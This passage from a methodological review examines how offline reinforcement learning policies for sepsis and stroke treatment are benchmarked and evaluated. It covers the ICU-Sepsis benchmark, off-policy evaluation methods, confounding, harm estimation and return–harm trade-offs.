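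*MIMIC-Sepsis* (Huang, Yang and Rahmani, 2025) gives the full method for selecting 35,239 patients from MIMIC-IV and processing their records, to make such work easier to reproduce. The data also include ventilation and antibiotics. Its benchmark tasks, such as predicting early death, do not test treatment policies.

### ICU-Sepsis

In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) turned MIMIC-III patient records into a downloadable table of probabilities, from which researchers can calculate any policy's survival rate exactly. They split the records into 4-hour blocks and used 47 measurements to group the blocks into clusters, each of which became a state. For every state and action, they counted how often each state came next and divided by the total to get the probabilities. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death, with no discounting, so a policy's expected return is its probability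 of survival.

Doctors rarely or never gave most of the treatments in most states. Choudhary and colleagues call an action admissible in a state if it occurred there more than 20 times. They estimated probabilities only for admissible actions and removed states that had none. Version 2 has 713 live states, in which the patient is still in treatment. With 25 actions, this gives 17,825 state–action pairs, of which only 2,238 (about 13%) are admissible.

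Choudhary and colleagues invented the probabilities for the other 15,587 pairs by averaging those of the supported actions in the same state. For example, if a state has two supported actions, with death rates of 10% and 20%, every other action has a death rate of 15%, including extreme doses that no doctor tried. As a result, a policy that chooses at random has a survival rate of 0.78, the same as the clinicians' policy. The best policy reaches 0.88.

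Choudhary and colleagues considered making unsupported actions fatal but decided against it. They wanted to compare learning algorithms, and under that rule the scores might have mostly reflected how quickly an algorithm learned to avoid such actions. They also warn researchers not to draw medical conclusions from the benchmark.

When Choudhary and colleagues lowered the threshold from 20 to 5, the best policy's survival rate rose to 0.96, which they considered unreasonably high. They suspected that the policy was exploiting rare actions that had gone well by chance. A calculation supports this explanation. If an action leads directly to survival or death and the true survival rate is 77%, the chance that all of the first six patients survive is about 21%, compared with only 0.4% for the first 21 patients.

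### Comparing policies when some dynamics are invented

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, examined how much the invented probabilities affect the results. They compared the default rule, which they call the mean rule, with the terminate rule, an option in the ICU-Sepsis software under which any unsupported action leads to the patient's death. The random policy has a survival rate of 0.780 under the mean rule and 0.008 under the terminate rule. The survival rate for the clinicians' policy falls from 0.782 to 0.416, because about 48% of patients treated under that policy would receive at least one unsupported action.

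The choice of rule could affect harm estimates even more. Suppose the reference action is to give neither fluids nor vasopressors, and doctors rarely did this in a particular state. The reference would behave like an average of the treatments they did give under the mean rule, but would always be fatal under the terminate rule, so no treatment could count as harmful compared with it.

Alif and colleagues replace the single survival rate with an interval. The terminate rule gives the lower bound because it treats every unsupported action as fatal, which is the worst case. The upper bound is the survival rate if every patient who receives an unsupported action survives, so it holds whatever the real effects of those actions. The mean rule gives a tighter upper bound if unsupported actions have "no hidden benefit", meaning that they are no better on average than the supported actions in the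 same state. If the probabilities for supported actions are correct, a policy is certain to beat another when its lower bound is above the other's upper bound.

BCQ, for example, is designed to stay close to the logged actions. One version of a policy trained with it can choose only supported actions, and the other has no such restriction.

| | Lower end | Upper end with no hidden benefit | Upper end without that assumption |
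|---|---|---|---|
| Supported actions only | 0.8034 | 0.8034 | 0.8034 |
| Unrestricted | 0.7050 | 0.8015 | 0.8382 |

The restricted policy has a single value, 0.8034, because it never uses the invented probabilities. The unrestricted policy gives an unsupported treatment to 13.3% of patients, so its highest possible value is 0.7050 + 0.133, or about 0.838. If we assume there is no hidden benefit, the restricted policy is better (0.8034 against 0.8015). Without that assumption, either policy could be better.

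The result also depends on a margin of only 0.2 percentage points. If unsupported actions raised the unrestricted policy's survival rate by more than that above the mean-rule value, the restricted policy would no longer be certain to have the higher survival rate. Repeated training runs of each policy varied by about the same amount. In contrast, the best policy limited to supported actions has a survival rate of 0.8751, which is higher than that of the unrestricted BCQ policy without any assumption about hidden benefit.

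Across a larger set of policies, Alif and colleagues could certify 72.9% of comparisons if they assumed no hidden benefit and 53.5% if they did not. Almost all of those certified without the assumption were between two policies that never take unsupported actions. When at least one policy did take them, they could certify 46.3% of comparisons with the assumption and only 6.6% without it. Half of the comparisons that needed the assumption could no longer be certified when the analysis allowed for 9% of the largest possible hidden benefit.

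Without the assumption, they could not certify that any policy beats the clinicians, whose range extends up to 0.892. That uncertainty comes partly from the benchmark leaving out rare treatments. The original records include those treatments and show that 77% of patients survived under the clinicians' actual decisions.

A certified comparison of two policies concerns average survival and does not establish how many individual patients the change would harm. Moving from the restricted BCQ policy to the best supported one raises survival from 0.8034 to 0.8751. Given only those two figures, anywhere from 0 to 12.5% of patients could be people who die under the new policy but would have survived under the old one.

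### Testing the intervals on a known simulator

Alif and colleagues tested their method on the sepsis simulator of Oberst and Sontag, where they could calculate the true value of every policy. They simulated 2,000 or 10,000 hospital stays, built benchmarks in the same way as ICU-Sepsis and trained policies with 20 methods. When they used the true probabilities for supported actions, all 152,237 certified comparisons were correct. The theorem rules out an error in 110,330 of these. The other 41,907 could have been wrong because they relied on the assumption of no hidden benefit.

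The assumption fits that simulator well because its unsupported actions are mostly harmful. Alif and colleagues also created artificial problems in which rare actions were better than common ones, and 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption there were wrong. Doctors may rarely use a treatment because it is dangerous, but also because it is new or expensive, so the assumption needs a medical justification for each treatment.

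A real benchmark also has to estimate the probabilities for supported actions. When Alif and colleagues estimated them on the sepsis simulator, 10.6% of certified comparisons were wrong. Most of the errors were between policies that never take unsupported actions, so changing the rule for those actions would not have prevented them. Selecting the same number of pairs by the largest gaps between interval midpoints gave a lower error rate, 8.1%. In one setting with 2,000 hospital stays and a threshold of 5, five methods appeared to beat a sixth in 89 certified comparisons, all of which were wrong.

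Alif and colleagues tried to allow for estimation error by resampling the hospital stays and widening the intervals. Across seven test settings, this reduced the error rate from 11.0% to 2.4%, but it also reduced the share of comparisons they could certify from 80% to 50%. They could not certify any comparisons using intervals with a formal 95% guarantee, because those intervals were too wide.

Combining different patients into one state added more errors. With 10,000 hospital stays, 7.5% of certified comparisons were wrong when the state was complete, but 43.7% were wrong when it left out diabetes. ICU-Sepsis also combines patients into clusters, and its true dynamics are unknown, so nobody can calculate its error rate in the same way. Even the 6.6% of comparisons that do not depend on hidden benefit could therefore be wrong for real patients.

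### What a dataset description should include

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge a policy evaluation:

- The origin of the data, including whether the patients are real, synthetic or simulated, which database they come from and how the researchers selected them.
- The grouping of treatments into actions. If one action covers a wide range of doses, its average outcome depends on which doses the doctors usually chose, and a new policy may choose differently.
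- The support for each action, meaning how often it occurs in each state. The description should also give the rule for rare actions and how often the policy under test takes them.
- The outcome, with its time limit. For synthetic data, the authors should report whether the generator reproduced the variables that determine the outcome.
- The reference action and its support in each state. If the reference is a group of treatments, as in Li and colleagues' HIV experiment, the authors should list them, because a patient could be worse off than under one treatment in the group and better off than under another.

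## Estimating a new policy's results from past decisions

Off-policy evaluation uses records of what happened under one policy to estimate what would happen under another. The simplest approach reweights the records so that they resemble those the new policy would have produced.

Suppose a clinic has records of eight patients and made one treatment decision for each. It operated on one of the four patients with severe disease and gave medication to two of the four with mild disease. A new policy would operate on every severe patient and medicate every mild one, so its decisions match the clinic's in three of the eight records.

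| Patient | Treatment | Outcome | Chance of that treatment at the clinic | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Surgery | 4 | 1/4 | 4 |
| Mild | Medication | 8 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Mild | Medication | 6 | 1/2 | 2 |

The plain average of these outcomes is 6. That is too high, because two of the three matching patients have mild disease, compared with half of all patients. Importance sampling corrects for this imbalance by weighting each record by the probability of the recorded action under the new policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. Records with actions the new policy would never take get a weight of zero. The weighted outcomes add up to 44, and dividing by eight patients gives 5.5.

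*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* describes this basic version as unbiased, but its estimate can be far from the true value in a small sample. If the clinic had operated on two severe patients, each scoring 4, the weighted outcomes would have added up to 60 and the estimate would have been 7.5. Weighted importance sampling divides instead by the sum of the weights, 12 in this case, which gives 5. Its estimates always lie within the range of the recorded outcomes, but they have some bias in small samples. Both versions need the behaviour policy's probabilities, which analysts usually have to estimate, and assume that the state includes everything that influenced the choice of treatment and the outcome.

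When each patient faces several decisions, the weight is the product of the ratios for all of them:

w = [π(a₀|x₀) / π_b(a₀|x₀)] × [π(a₁|x₁) / π_b(a₁|x₁)] × …

Here π is the new policy and π_b the behaviour policy. The evaluator multiplies each patient's whole return by this weight, as Bansal and Sharma do with their intensive care data. The number of usable patients falls quickly as the sequence of decisions gets longer. Suppose a dataset has 8,916 patients and each monthly decision has an independent 50% chance of matching the new policy. After 13 months, only about one patient would have matched every decision. With a 90% chance of a match each month, about 16 patients would match for all 60 months.

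Decisions made after an outcome cannot affect it, so an evaluator can weight the third month's outcome by the first three ratios and ignore the rest. This is called "per-decision" weighting, although each weight is still the product of all the ratios up to that outcome. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a study of intensive care, uses it alongside whole-trajectory weights because it can reduce variance when trajectories are long.

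### Weighting one decision at a time

An evaluator can avoid multiplying the ratios across decisions by weighting each outcome only by the ratio for the decision just before it. This keeps the weights moderate, but the result is no longer an estimate of the new policy's return.

A hypothetical drug slightly lowers a patient's score in the month they take it. The patient will be stable the next month if they take it and unstable if they don't.

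| | Outcome without the drug | Outcome with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Stable this month | 10 | 9 |
| Unstable this month | 4 | 3 |

If the clinic prescribed the drug by coin toss, half of its records come from stable patients. Weighting single decisions gives an average of (9 + 3)/2 = 6 for always prescribing the drug and (10 + 4)/2 = 7 for never prescribing it. This estimate ranks the policies in the wrong order, because after the first month, patients who always take the drug score 9 every month and those who never take it score 4.

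The weights adjust for the clinic's choice in each recorded month but not for the earlier choices that made the patient stable or unstable, so the mix of situations is still the one the old policy produced. The result is the average immediate outcome if the new policy made a single decision in each recorded situation and the old policy made all the others. Including the previous month's ratio solves the problem in this example, because the estimate then uses only patients who took the drug in both months, and all of them score 9. The effects of real treatments can last much longer, so the evaluator would need more ratios.

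Li and colleagues give a single-decision formula for their HIV experiment. A harm estimate calculated this way, like an outcome estimate, covers the situations that past treatment produced but leaves out any change in how often patients would reach those situations under the new policy.

### Effective sample size

A weighted estimate may depend on very few patients. The effective sample size measures this:

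effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of patients if all weights are equal, and approaches 1 if one patient has nearly all the weight. In the example of eight patients, the weights 4, 2 and 2 give 64/24, or about 2.7. If 99 of 100 patients have a weight of 1 and the other has a weight of 100, it is 3.9. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026), a study of language model training, explains that the variance of a weighted average is roughly the ordinary variance divided by the effective sample size, if the weights are only weakly related to the quantity being averaged.

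Recent clinical studies report very low effective sample sizes. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, evaluated a policy for drug treatment after a stroke and found an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients, or 0.21%. Rhee uses 10% as the minimum for a reliable estimate. The policy often recommended an anticoagulant alone, which doctors had prescribed to only 2.5% of patients. The largest weight for any patient was 9.8 × 10¹⁴. Since each patient had only two treatment decisions, the behaviour model must have assigned that patient's treatments probabilities of around 3 in 100 million, which are far too small to estimate from 44,894 patients.

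Even a policy similar to the clinicians' own can have this problem. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained one policy only to imitate clinicians. On 500 test patients, its effective sample size was 2.46. Their main policy had an effective sample size of 1.9, and a single patient carried two thirds of the total weight.

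Small differences between the new policy and the old one compound over a sequence of decisions. If the new policy makes each recorded action either half or one and a half times as likely as it was under the old policy, with equal chance, the average ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and the average squared ratio is 1.25. The effective sample size after ten decisions is then about 1/1.25¹⁰ of the patients, or 11%, and after 20 decisions it is about 1%. Patients in the test set of Pei and colleagues averaged about ten decisions each.

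Researchers often cap the importance weights. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) limits the weight of a trajectory with H decisions to 1.438^H, about 38 for ten decisions. Pei and colleagues keep each ratio between 1/20 and 20. For a policy that always took the action with the highest estimated value, 92% of the ratios reached one of these limits. Caps reduce the variance but change the policy being evaluated, because the capped weights no longer match its probabilities.

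An estimate can have a high effective sample size and still be untrustworthy. If doctors never gave a certain kind of patient the treatment the new policy would choose, the data contain no record of that combination to weight heavily. The weights may then look well balanced even though the estimate leaves out those patients.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation uses regression instead of weights. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that each target uses the action the new policy would take next, in place of the action with the highest estimate:

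target = outcome + γ × estimate for the new policy's action in the next state

The evaluator repeats the regression many times, then averages the estimates for the new policy's actions in patients' starting states. In the stabilising drug example, with γ = 0.9, a patient who starts out stable has an estimated return of 90 under a policy that always prescribes the drug and 46 under one that never does. The two policies are now ranked correctly, even though the treatments in the records were decided by coin toss.

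The method needs a state that captures both what guided treatment and what determines later outcomes, a regression that can represent the policy's true values, and records of the actions the policy would take. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that evaluating a policy is easier than finding the best one because it requires data only along that policy's path. Where those data are missing, the regression still produces an estimate by extrapolating from other patients and treatments.

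A narrow confidence interval around a policy's estimated score can be misleading. Bansal and Sharma compared six policies using weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation, giving survival a weight of 0.1 and length of stay a weight of 0.9. One policy had the highest score by weighted importance sampling (0.891) and the lowest by fitted Q-evaluation (0.238), yet the confidence interval for the fitted Q-evaluation score was only 0.001 wide.

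### Why a learner's own estimate is a poor test

Fitted Q-iteration and similar algorithms already estimate how well their policy will do, but the estimate tends to be too high. Suppose 25 treatments are equally good and the estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 25 estimates will exceed the true value by about 0.2 on average. An algorithm that chooses the treatment with the highest estimate therefore tends to choose one that it has overestimated, and it carries that error into the targets for earlier decisions.

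Across about 450 training runs on the stroke data, Rhee found that learners' own estimates were between 5 and 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Fitted Q-evaluation has errors too, but it evaluates a fixed policy and does not search for the highest estimate in each round.

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measures policy quality with the learner's own value estimates, subtracting its value for the clinician's action from its value for the policy's action. The difference was +0.0138 for a new method and −0.0169 for the standard method it modifies. A learner that favours actions it values highly will tend to score well on this measure whether or not its estimates are right. The two scores also do not share a scale, because they come from different value models and Wanjari trained the new method's model on outcomes that included a penalty for unfamiliar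 actions.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a regression and uses weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all patients of

predicted outcome under the new policy + weight × (recorded outcome − predicted outcome for the recorded action)

Suppose a regression predicts an outcome of 5 for severe patients who have surgery and 7 for mild patients who receive medication. Half of the eight patients are severe, so the average prediction is 6. The recorded outcomes differ from the predictions by −1 for the one severe patient who had surgery, and by +1 and −1 for the two mild patients who received medication. With weights of 4, 2 and 2, these errors add up to −4, or −0.5 per patient. The corrected estimate is 5.5, the same as before.

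In large samples, the estimate is accurate if either the regression or the weights are right. This is because a correct regression has errors that average out to zero whatever the weights, while correct weights allow the correction to remove the regression's mistakes. The version for sequences applies cumulative weights to the errors at every step, so it can still depend on a few patients.

Pei and colleagues' main policy for treating sepsis uses a language model trained on clinicians' decisions to propose treatments, and a separate value model to choose among them. Survival scores +1 and death −1, with discounting, so any policy's true return must lie between −1 and 1.

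| Policy | Doubly robust | Fitted Q-evaluation | Effective sample size (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, as modelled | 0.667 | 0.567 | 500 |
| Language model with value-based choice | 0.881 | 0.685 | 1.9 |
| Imitation of clinicians | −0.481 | 0.583 | 2.46 |
| Neural SARSA-Q, a standard value-based policy | −0.517 | 0.646 | 1.0 |
| Random treatment | −1.498 | 0.395 | 1.0 |

A policy that imitates clinicians should do about as well as they do, but its doubly robust estimate is −0.481, compared with 0.667 for the clinicians. The estimate for random treatment is an impossible value. The main policy's reported gain of 0.214 over clinicians depends on the same kind of correction, and its effective sample size is even smaller than the imitation policy's.

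Fitted Q-evaluation and the doubly robust method both favour the policy of Pei and colleagues, who consider agreement between the two more informative than either estimate alone. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the doubly robust estimate includes the predictions from fitted Q-evaluation. The gain estimated by fitted Q-evaluation is 0.118, only slightly larger than the 0.100 difference between the two methods' estimates for the clinicians.

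At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues mixed each policy with the clinicians' behaviour to keep the weights from becoming too large. The doubly robust gain there was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. The patients and the range of treatments also differed from those at the first site, so we cannot tell from the smaller gain which estimate was wrong at the first site.

### A gain that disappeared: treatment after a stroke

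Rhee's study, published in August 2026, shows how fitted Q-evaluation can also produce a misleading gain. The data come from a Korean registry with 129,033 stroke admissions to 20 hospitals. The main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted after national guidelines changed in 2018. Each patient has two decision points, during acute care and at discharge, with six possible combinations of drugs that prevent clots or lower cholesterol. The outcome is disability after three months on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

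Rhee tested five families of algorithms:

- Behaviour cloning imitates doctors' decisions.
- BCQ excludes actions that the data make unlikely.
- Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimated value of rarely recorded actions.
- Implicit Q-learning estimates values using only recorded actions.
- Decision Transformer predicts actions from the patient's history and a target return.

In a first comparison using the same reward, none of the methods showed a clear improvement over doctors. Implicit Q-learning scored worse than the doctors on fitted Q-evaluation, which was unavailable for Decision Transformer. Rhee then used conservative Q-learning, with one fixed setting, to study how the reward definition affected the result. The study includes 14 reward designs, six of which Rhee treats as central.

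The standard reward is higher for patients with less disability. One variant adds a penalty if the patient gets substantially worse within 72 hours. Other variants adjust for prognosis. For these, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from 743 baseline characteristics, excluding treatments, and used the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes as the reward. The full adjustment also does this for early deterioration.

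| Disability in the reward | Early deterioration in the reward | Estimated gain over doctors | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, as recorded | No penalty | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 |
| 3 months, as recorded | As recorded | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 |
| 3 months, adjusted | No penalty | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 |
| 3 months, adjusted | As recorded | −0.0065 | −0.0111 to −0.0019 |
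| 3 months, adjusted | Adjusted | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 |
| 1 year, as recorded | No penalty | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 |
| 1 year, adjusted | No penalty | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 |

The largest three-month gain was +0.0101 (p = 0.0002), but with full adjustment it fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). Even the larger gain would be a small benefit for patients. If it came entirely from less disability, it would equal 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, on which Rhee treats one point as the smallest difference that matters.

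The p-value also overstates the evidence because it comes from 15 evaluations that reuse the same patients in different splits. Rhee considers a correction for this overlap that raises the standard error by 12%. The usual form of that correction for repeated cross-validation would raise the standard error by about 120%, giving a p-value of about 0.04.

### How prognosis can look like a treatment effect

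Suppose two treatments work equally well, and half of the patients have mild disease and half have severe disease. Doctors give treatment A to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones, and treatment B to the rest. Mild patients score 8 and severe patients score 4, whichever treatment they receive. Patients on A then average 7.2 and patients on B average 4.8. Ignoring severity would make giving everyone A appear to raise the average outcome from 6 to 7.2. If the reward is instead the difference between the actual outcome and the outcome predicted from severity, every patient's reward is zero and the false gain disappears.

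In a perfect evaluation, subtracting the prediction would lower every policy's value by the same amount and leave the differences between policies unchanged, because the prediction depends only on characteristics fixed before treatment. The fall in Rhee's estimated gains therefore suggests that the original evaluation had not fully separated the effects of severity from those of treatment. Other changes may have contributed. Rhee trained a new policy for each reward, and the adjusted three-month reward, as Rhee defines it, also drops an extra penalty for death and a bonus for near-complete recovery. The gain disappeared completely in the one-year comparison, which is cleaner because the one-year rewards include neither the penalty nor the bonus.

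The adjustment can also remove part of a real benefit. If treatment A adds one point for everyone in the example, the predictions for mild patients already include most of that point, because most of them receive A. Comparing adjusted outcomes between everyone on A and everyone on B then shows a benefit of only 0.64 points. Rhee estimates that the stroke adjustment could remove up to 27% of a treatment effect. Correcting for a loss of that size would raise the gain from +0.0033 to about +0.0045. The 27% limit assumes that everyone benefits equally and comes from data on statins, which 90% of patients received.

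The adjustment also cannot remove differences between patients that the registry does not record. The final interval, from −0.0024 to +0.0075, still includes the gain of +0.0069 from the standard reward. The study therefore shows that the evidence for an improvement was unreliable, but it does not establish that the policy was no better than doctors.

Rhee's other checks support the same conclusion. With separate outcome models for patients who did and did not receive statins, the estimated benefit shrank by 75% after the adjustment, and by 90% among patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. No treatment comparison showed a significant reduction in repeat ischaemic strokes. Under the standard reward, a doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from the fitted Q-evaluation estimate by 0.055, eight times the apparent gain.

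The E-value, a common test for hidden confounding, did not reveal this problem. It measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be related to both treatment and outcome to explain away a result. Rhee calculated an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101, which would normally suggest a robust finding. Rhee argues that the test misses the problem because it concerns factors outside the data, whereas here the recorded outcome itself carried information about severity. The calculation is also unusual because it depends on the gain divided by its standard error. Treating all 15 evaluations as independent therefore raises the E-value to 302, even though the patients and the gain stay the same.

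### Estimating harm from the same records

All of these errors can affect an estimate of individual harm. In the earlier example of an action with an average gain of 0.5 points and uncorrelated outcomes, the harm rate was 36%. If confounding reduces the estimated gain to zero, the estimated harm rate rises to 50%. If confounding doubles the estimated gain to one point, the estimated harm rate falls to 24%. Sparse data add uncertainty about both the averages and the scatter around them.

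Estimating harm involves a problem that estimating return does not, because harm depends on how each person's outcomes under different actions are paired, and records contain only the outcome of the action taken. Importance sampling therefore weights a model's predictions of harm, whereas for return it weights recorded outcomes. Better weights can correct the mix of patients but not the predictions. Doubly robust methods can improve the estimated averages used in a harm formula by comparing predicted outcomes with recorded ones, but they cannot correct the assumed pairing because the records contain no pairs to compare it with.

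### Using one harm model for training and grading

A further problem arises if the model that sets the penalty also grades the resulting policy. Suppose two drugs each harm 20% of patients in every group, but a harm model wrongly estimates 10% for one drug and 30% for the other in each group. The harm-aware policy chooses the drug with the lower estimate. The harm-unaware policy chooses for other reasons, so it picks that drug only about half the time. The model therefore estimates that the harm-aware policy harms 10% of patients and the harm-unaware policy about 20%, although both harm 20%.

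| | Harm-unaware policy | Harm-aware policy |
|---|---|---|
| Harm rate according to the training model | 20% | 10% |
| True harm rate | 20% | 20% |

Measured with the same model, harm would appear to have halved even though the penalty had made no difference, because training had only steered the policy towards drugs whose harm the model underestimated. A reduction measured this way confirms that the policy learned to lower the model's estimate, which is what the penalty rewards. Li and colleagues use the same notation for the estimated harm rate in their penalty and in their HIV harm estimate, and their main text describes no separate model for evaluation. The reduction they report may be real, but the estimate cannot show whether it is or whether it comes from the model's errors.

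Sample splitting deals with errors that arise by chance. The evaluator trains the policy and its harm model on some patients and fits a new harm model on others. In the example, if the errors were random, the new model's errors would be unrelated to the policy's choices and both policies would score about 20%. The data must be split by patient, because months from one person's record are not independent. Splitting also leaves fewer patients for each model, which is a problem when some treatments are already rare.

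Splitting the patients into two groups does not remove errors that both groups share. If doctors tend to give one of the drugs to healthier patients and the records do not include the difference, both models will underestimate that drug's harm. Both models will also share an error if they assume the wrong outcome correlation. With synthetic patients, both parts of the data come from the same generator, so any error in its treatment effects will appear in both.

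Evaluating a policy with a different type of model from the one that chooses treatments can reveal errors caused by the first model's form, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship. However, the evaluation is less independent if both models learn from the same people. Pei and colleagues trained their evaluation models separately from the value model that chooses treatments, but used the same 4,043 training patients for both. A chance pattern among those patients could therefore influence both the choice of treatment and its estimated value.

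An evaluator who uses bounds does not have to assume a correlation. However, bounds do not correct for confounding, missing treatments or errors in the estimated outcomes, and they may be too wide to settle a comparison. The evaluator can combine them with sample splitting and a separate model, but any confounding that affects all the data remains.

### Agreement with clinicians

Some studies measure how often a policy makes the same decision as clinicians instead of making these estimates. Wanjari reports this agreement as evidence of safety. The new method agreed with clinicians on 97.86% of extreme actions, such as giving no treatment or very high doses. In the last few steps of each patient's record, agreement was 86.4%, compared with 75.0% for the standard method. Wanjari counts agreement in those final steps as a good sign even when the patient died.

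A policy that copies clinicians perfectly also copies any harm they do. If the clinic in the four-patient example had operated on everyone at both visits, a policy of operating twice would agree with it completely, even though half of the policy's decisions would do harm relative to medication. A policy that avoided this harm would have to disagree with the clinic.

Agreement with clinicians limits harm when harm is measured against what the clinician did, because an identical decision cannot leave the patient worse off. Wanjari's new method agreed with clinicians on 64.2% of decisions, so at most 35.8% of its decisions could do immediate harm by this standard. This figure does not measure how many of them would do harm or how severe the harm would be.

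Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, examined whether patients did worse when their treatment differed more from a policy's recommendations. After adjusting for age, severity and other baseline characteristics, they found that an increase of one standard deviation in disagreement with their own policy was associated with about 60% higher odds of death. They describe this as an association, not a causal effect.

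Severity of illness could produce an association between disagreement with the policy and death even if the policy's advice were bad. A policy that always recommended low doses would disagree most with the treatment of the sickest patients, who receive the highest doses and are most likely to die. Adjusting for patients' condition at baseline would not fully remove this pattern, because some patients deteriorate later and then receive more treatment. Tan and colleagues tested a random policy as a check and found only weak or inconsistent associations. A policy of constant low doses would have been a more demanding check, because its disagreement with clinicians would rise with the dose they gave.

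They chose this analysis partly because their policies were trained on different rewards, which they considered a barrier to standard off-policy evaluation. An evaluator can still compare such policies by estimating the same outcome, such as survival, for each one.

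## Measuring the trade-off between return and harm

The penalty weight β is the largest loss of return that training allows for each unit of harm removed. With β = 3 and harm measured as a rate, training allows the average outcome at a decision to fall by up to 0.3 points if this cuts the risk of harm by 10 percentage points.

### Why penalty weights cannot be compared across tasks

The appropriate penalty weight β depends on the outcome scale. If researchers change a symptom scale from 0–10 to 0–100, every outcome becomes ten times larger while the harm rate stays the same, so β has to rise from 3 to 30 to produce the same policy. A penalty on the harm value avoids this problem because losses grow with outcomes. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) address a similar problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* with a method that makes tuning independent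 of the relative numerical scales of reward and cost.

Even on a common scale, the same β can be severe in one task and have no effect in another. For example, a treatment that harms 20% of patients remains worthwhile until β reaches 10 if its average gain is 2 points, but only until β reaches 0.5 if its average gain is 0.1 points.

Researchers therefore have to search for a suitable weight in each task. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 on simulated navigation and movement tasks. The highest usable weight for a task is the largest that keeps the return above 75% of its unpenalised level. In the CarGoal navigation task, no weight met the study's rule for choosing a fixed penalty, so the experiment used the smallest, 0.3.

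### Limiting harm directly

A designer can instead look for the policy with the highest return among those whose harm is at most δ. People can discuss a limit such as "harm in no more than 5% of decisions" without knowing the outcome scale, but its meaning depends on the reference action and what the evaluator counts.

A common training method treats the penalty weight as adjustable. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the update, which in the notation used here is

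new β = max(0, β + η × (harm − δ))

where η is a step size. The weight rises while harm exceeds the limit and falls when harm is below it. Stooke and colleagues point out that such methods tend to oscillate and overshoot, so the policy can break the limit during training. With logged data, each update also relies on an estimate of harm, and a policy that meets the limit according to the estimate may exceed it in reality.

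As Li and colleagues argue, each β corresponds to a harm limit equal to the amount of harm caused by the policy trained with that β. This is because any policy with a higher return and no more harm would also have a higher penalised return. But some limits can have a best policy that no β selects. Their proof also states that the best policy always causes as much harm as the limit allows, which is wrong when the limit is loose. For example, if the harm-unaware policy has a harm rate of 10%, raising the limit from 20% to 30% doesn't change the best policy.

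A policy can easily meet a limit on harm if its return does not matter. Jin and Egami note that treating people at random, each with probability α, keeps the harm rate at or below α whatever the treatment does. Evidence that a policy stayed within its limit is therefore incomplete without a measure of its return.

### Policies that no penalty weight selects

One policy dominates another if it has at least as much return and less harm, or more return and no more harm. The return–harm frontier contains the policies that no other available policy dominates. In the four-patient example, medication followed by surgery has a return of 26, and surgery followed by medication has a return of 29. Both policies make two harmful decisions, so the second dominates the first, and the first is not on the frontier.

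Researchers often trace the frontier by training a policy at each of several values of β. This can miss some of it. Suppose only three policies are available:

| Policy | Return | Harm | Penalised return at β = 5 | At β = 10 | At β = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| B | 7.5 | 0.2 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

All three policies are on the frontier, and B is the best if the limit is 0.2. But B has a higher penalised return than A only when β is above 12.5, and higher than C only when β is below 7.5, so no value of β makes B the best of the three. A sweep over β selects A below 10 and C above 10, and an evaluator who saw only those results might conclude that no policy lies between them.

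*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the full frontier from the smaller set of policies that are best for some weighted sum of the objectives. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a similar example with single decisions and deterministic policies, which always choose the same action in the same state.

B can be the best policy under another scoring rule, known as Tchebycheff scalarisation. This rule measures a policy's shortfall from an ideal result on each objective, multiplies each shortfall by a weight and keeps only the largest. If the ideal is a return of 10 with no harm, and one unit of harm counts as 15 points, the largest weighted shortfall is 6 for A, 3 for B and 4 for C, so B is best. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) use a smoothed version of this rule in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning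 Pareto Coverage Sets*. They prove that every point on the frontier is best for some choice of weights, provided that the problem has finitely many states and actions and that policies may randomise.

### What randomising changes

If a clinic assigns each patient to A or C by coin toss, the average return is 8 and the average harm is 0.2, which is half a point more return than B for the same harm. Assigning 37.5% of patients to A instead matches B's return of 7.5 and reduces harm to 0.15. Once the clinic can randomise, B is no longer on the frontier, and the clinic can improve on any policy the sweep missed.

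The clinic has to toss the coin once per patient and keep to the result. Tossing it again at each visit creates a different policy, because earlier treatments change later states. The return and harm of that policy might not be halfway between those of A and C.

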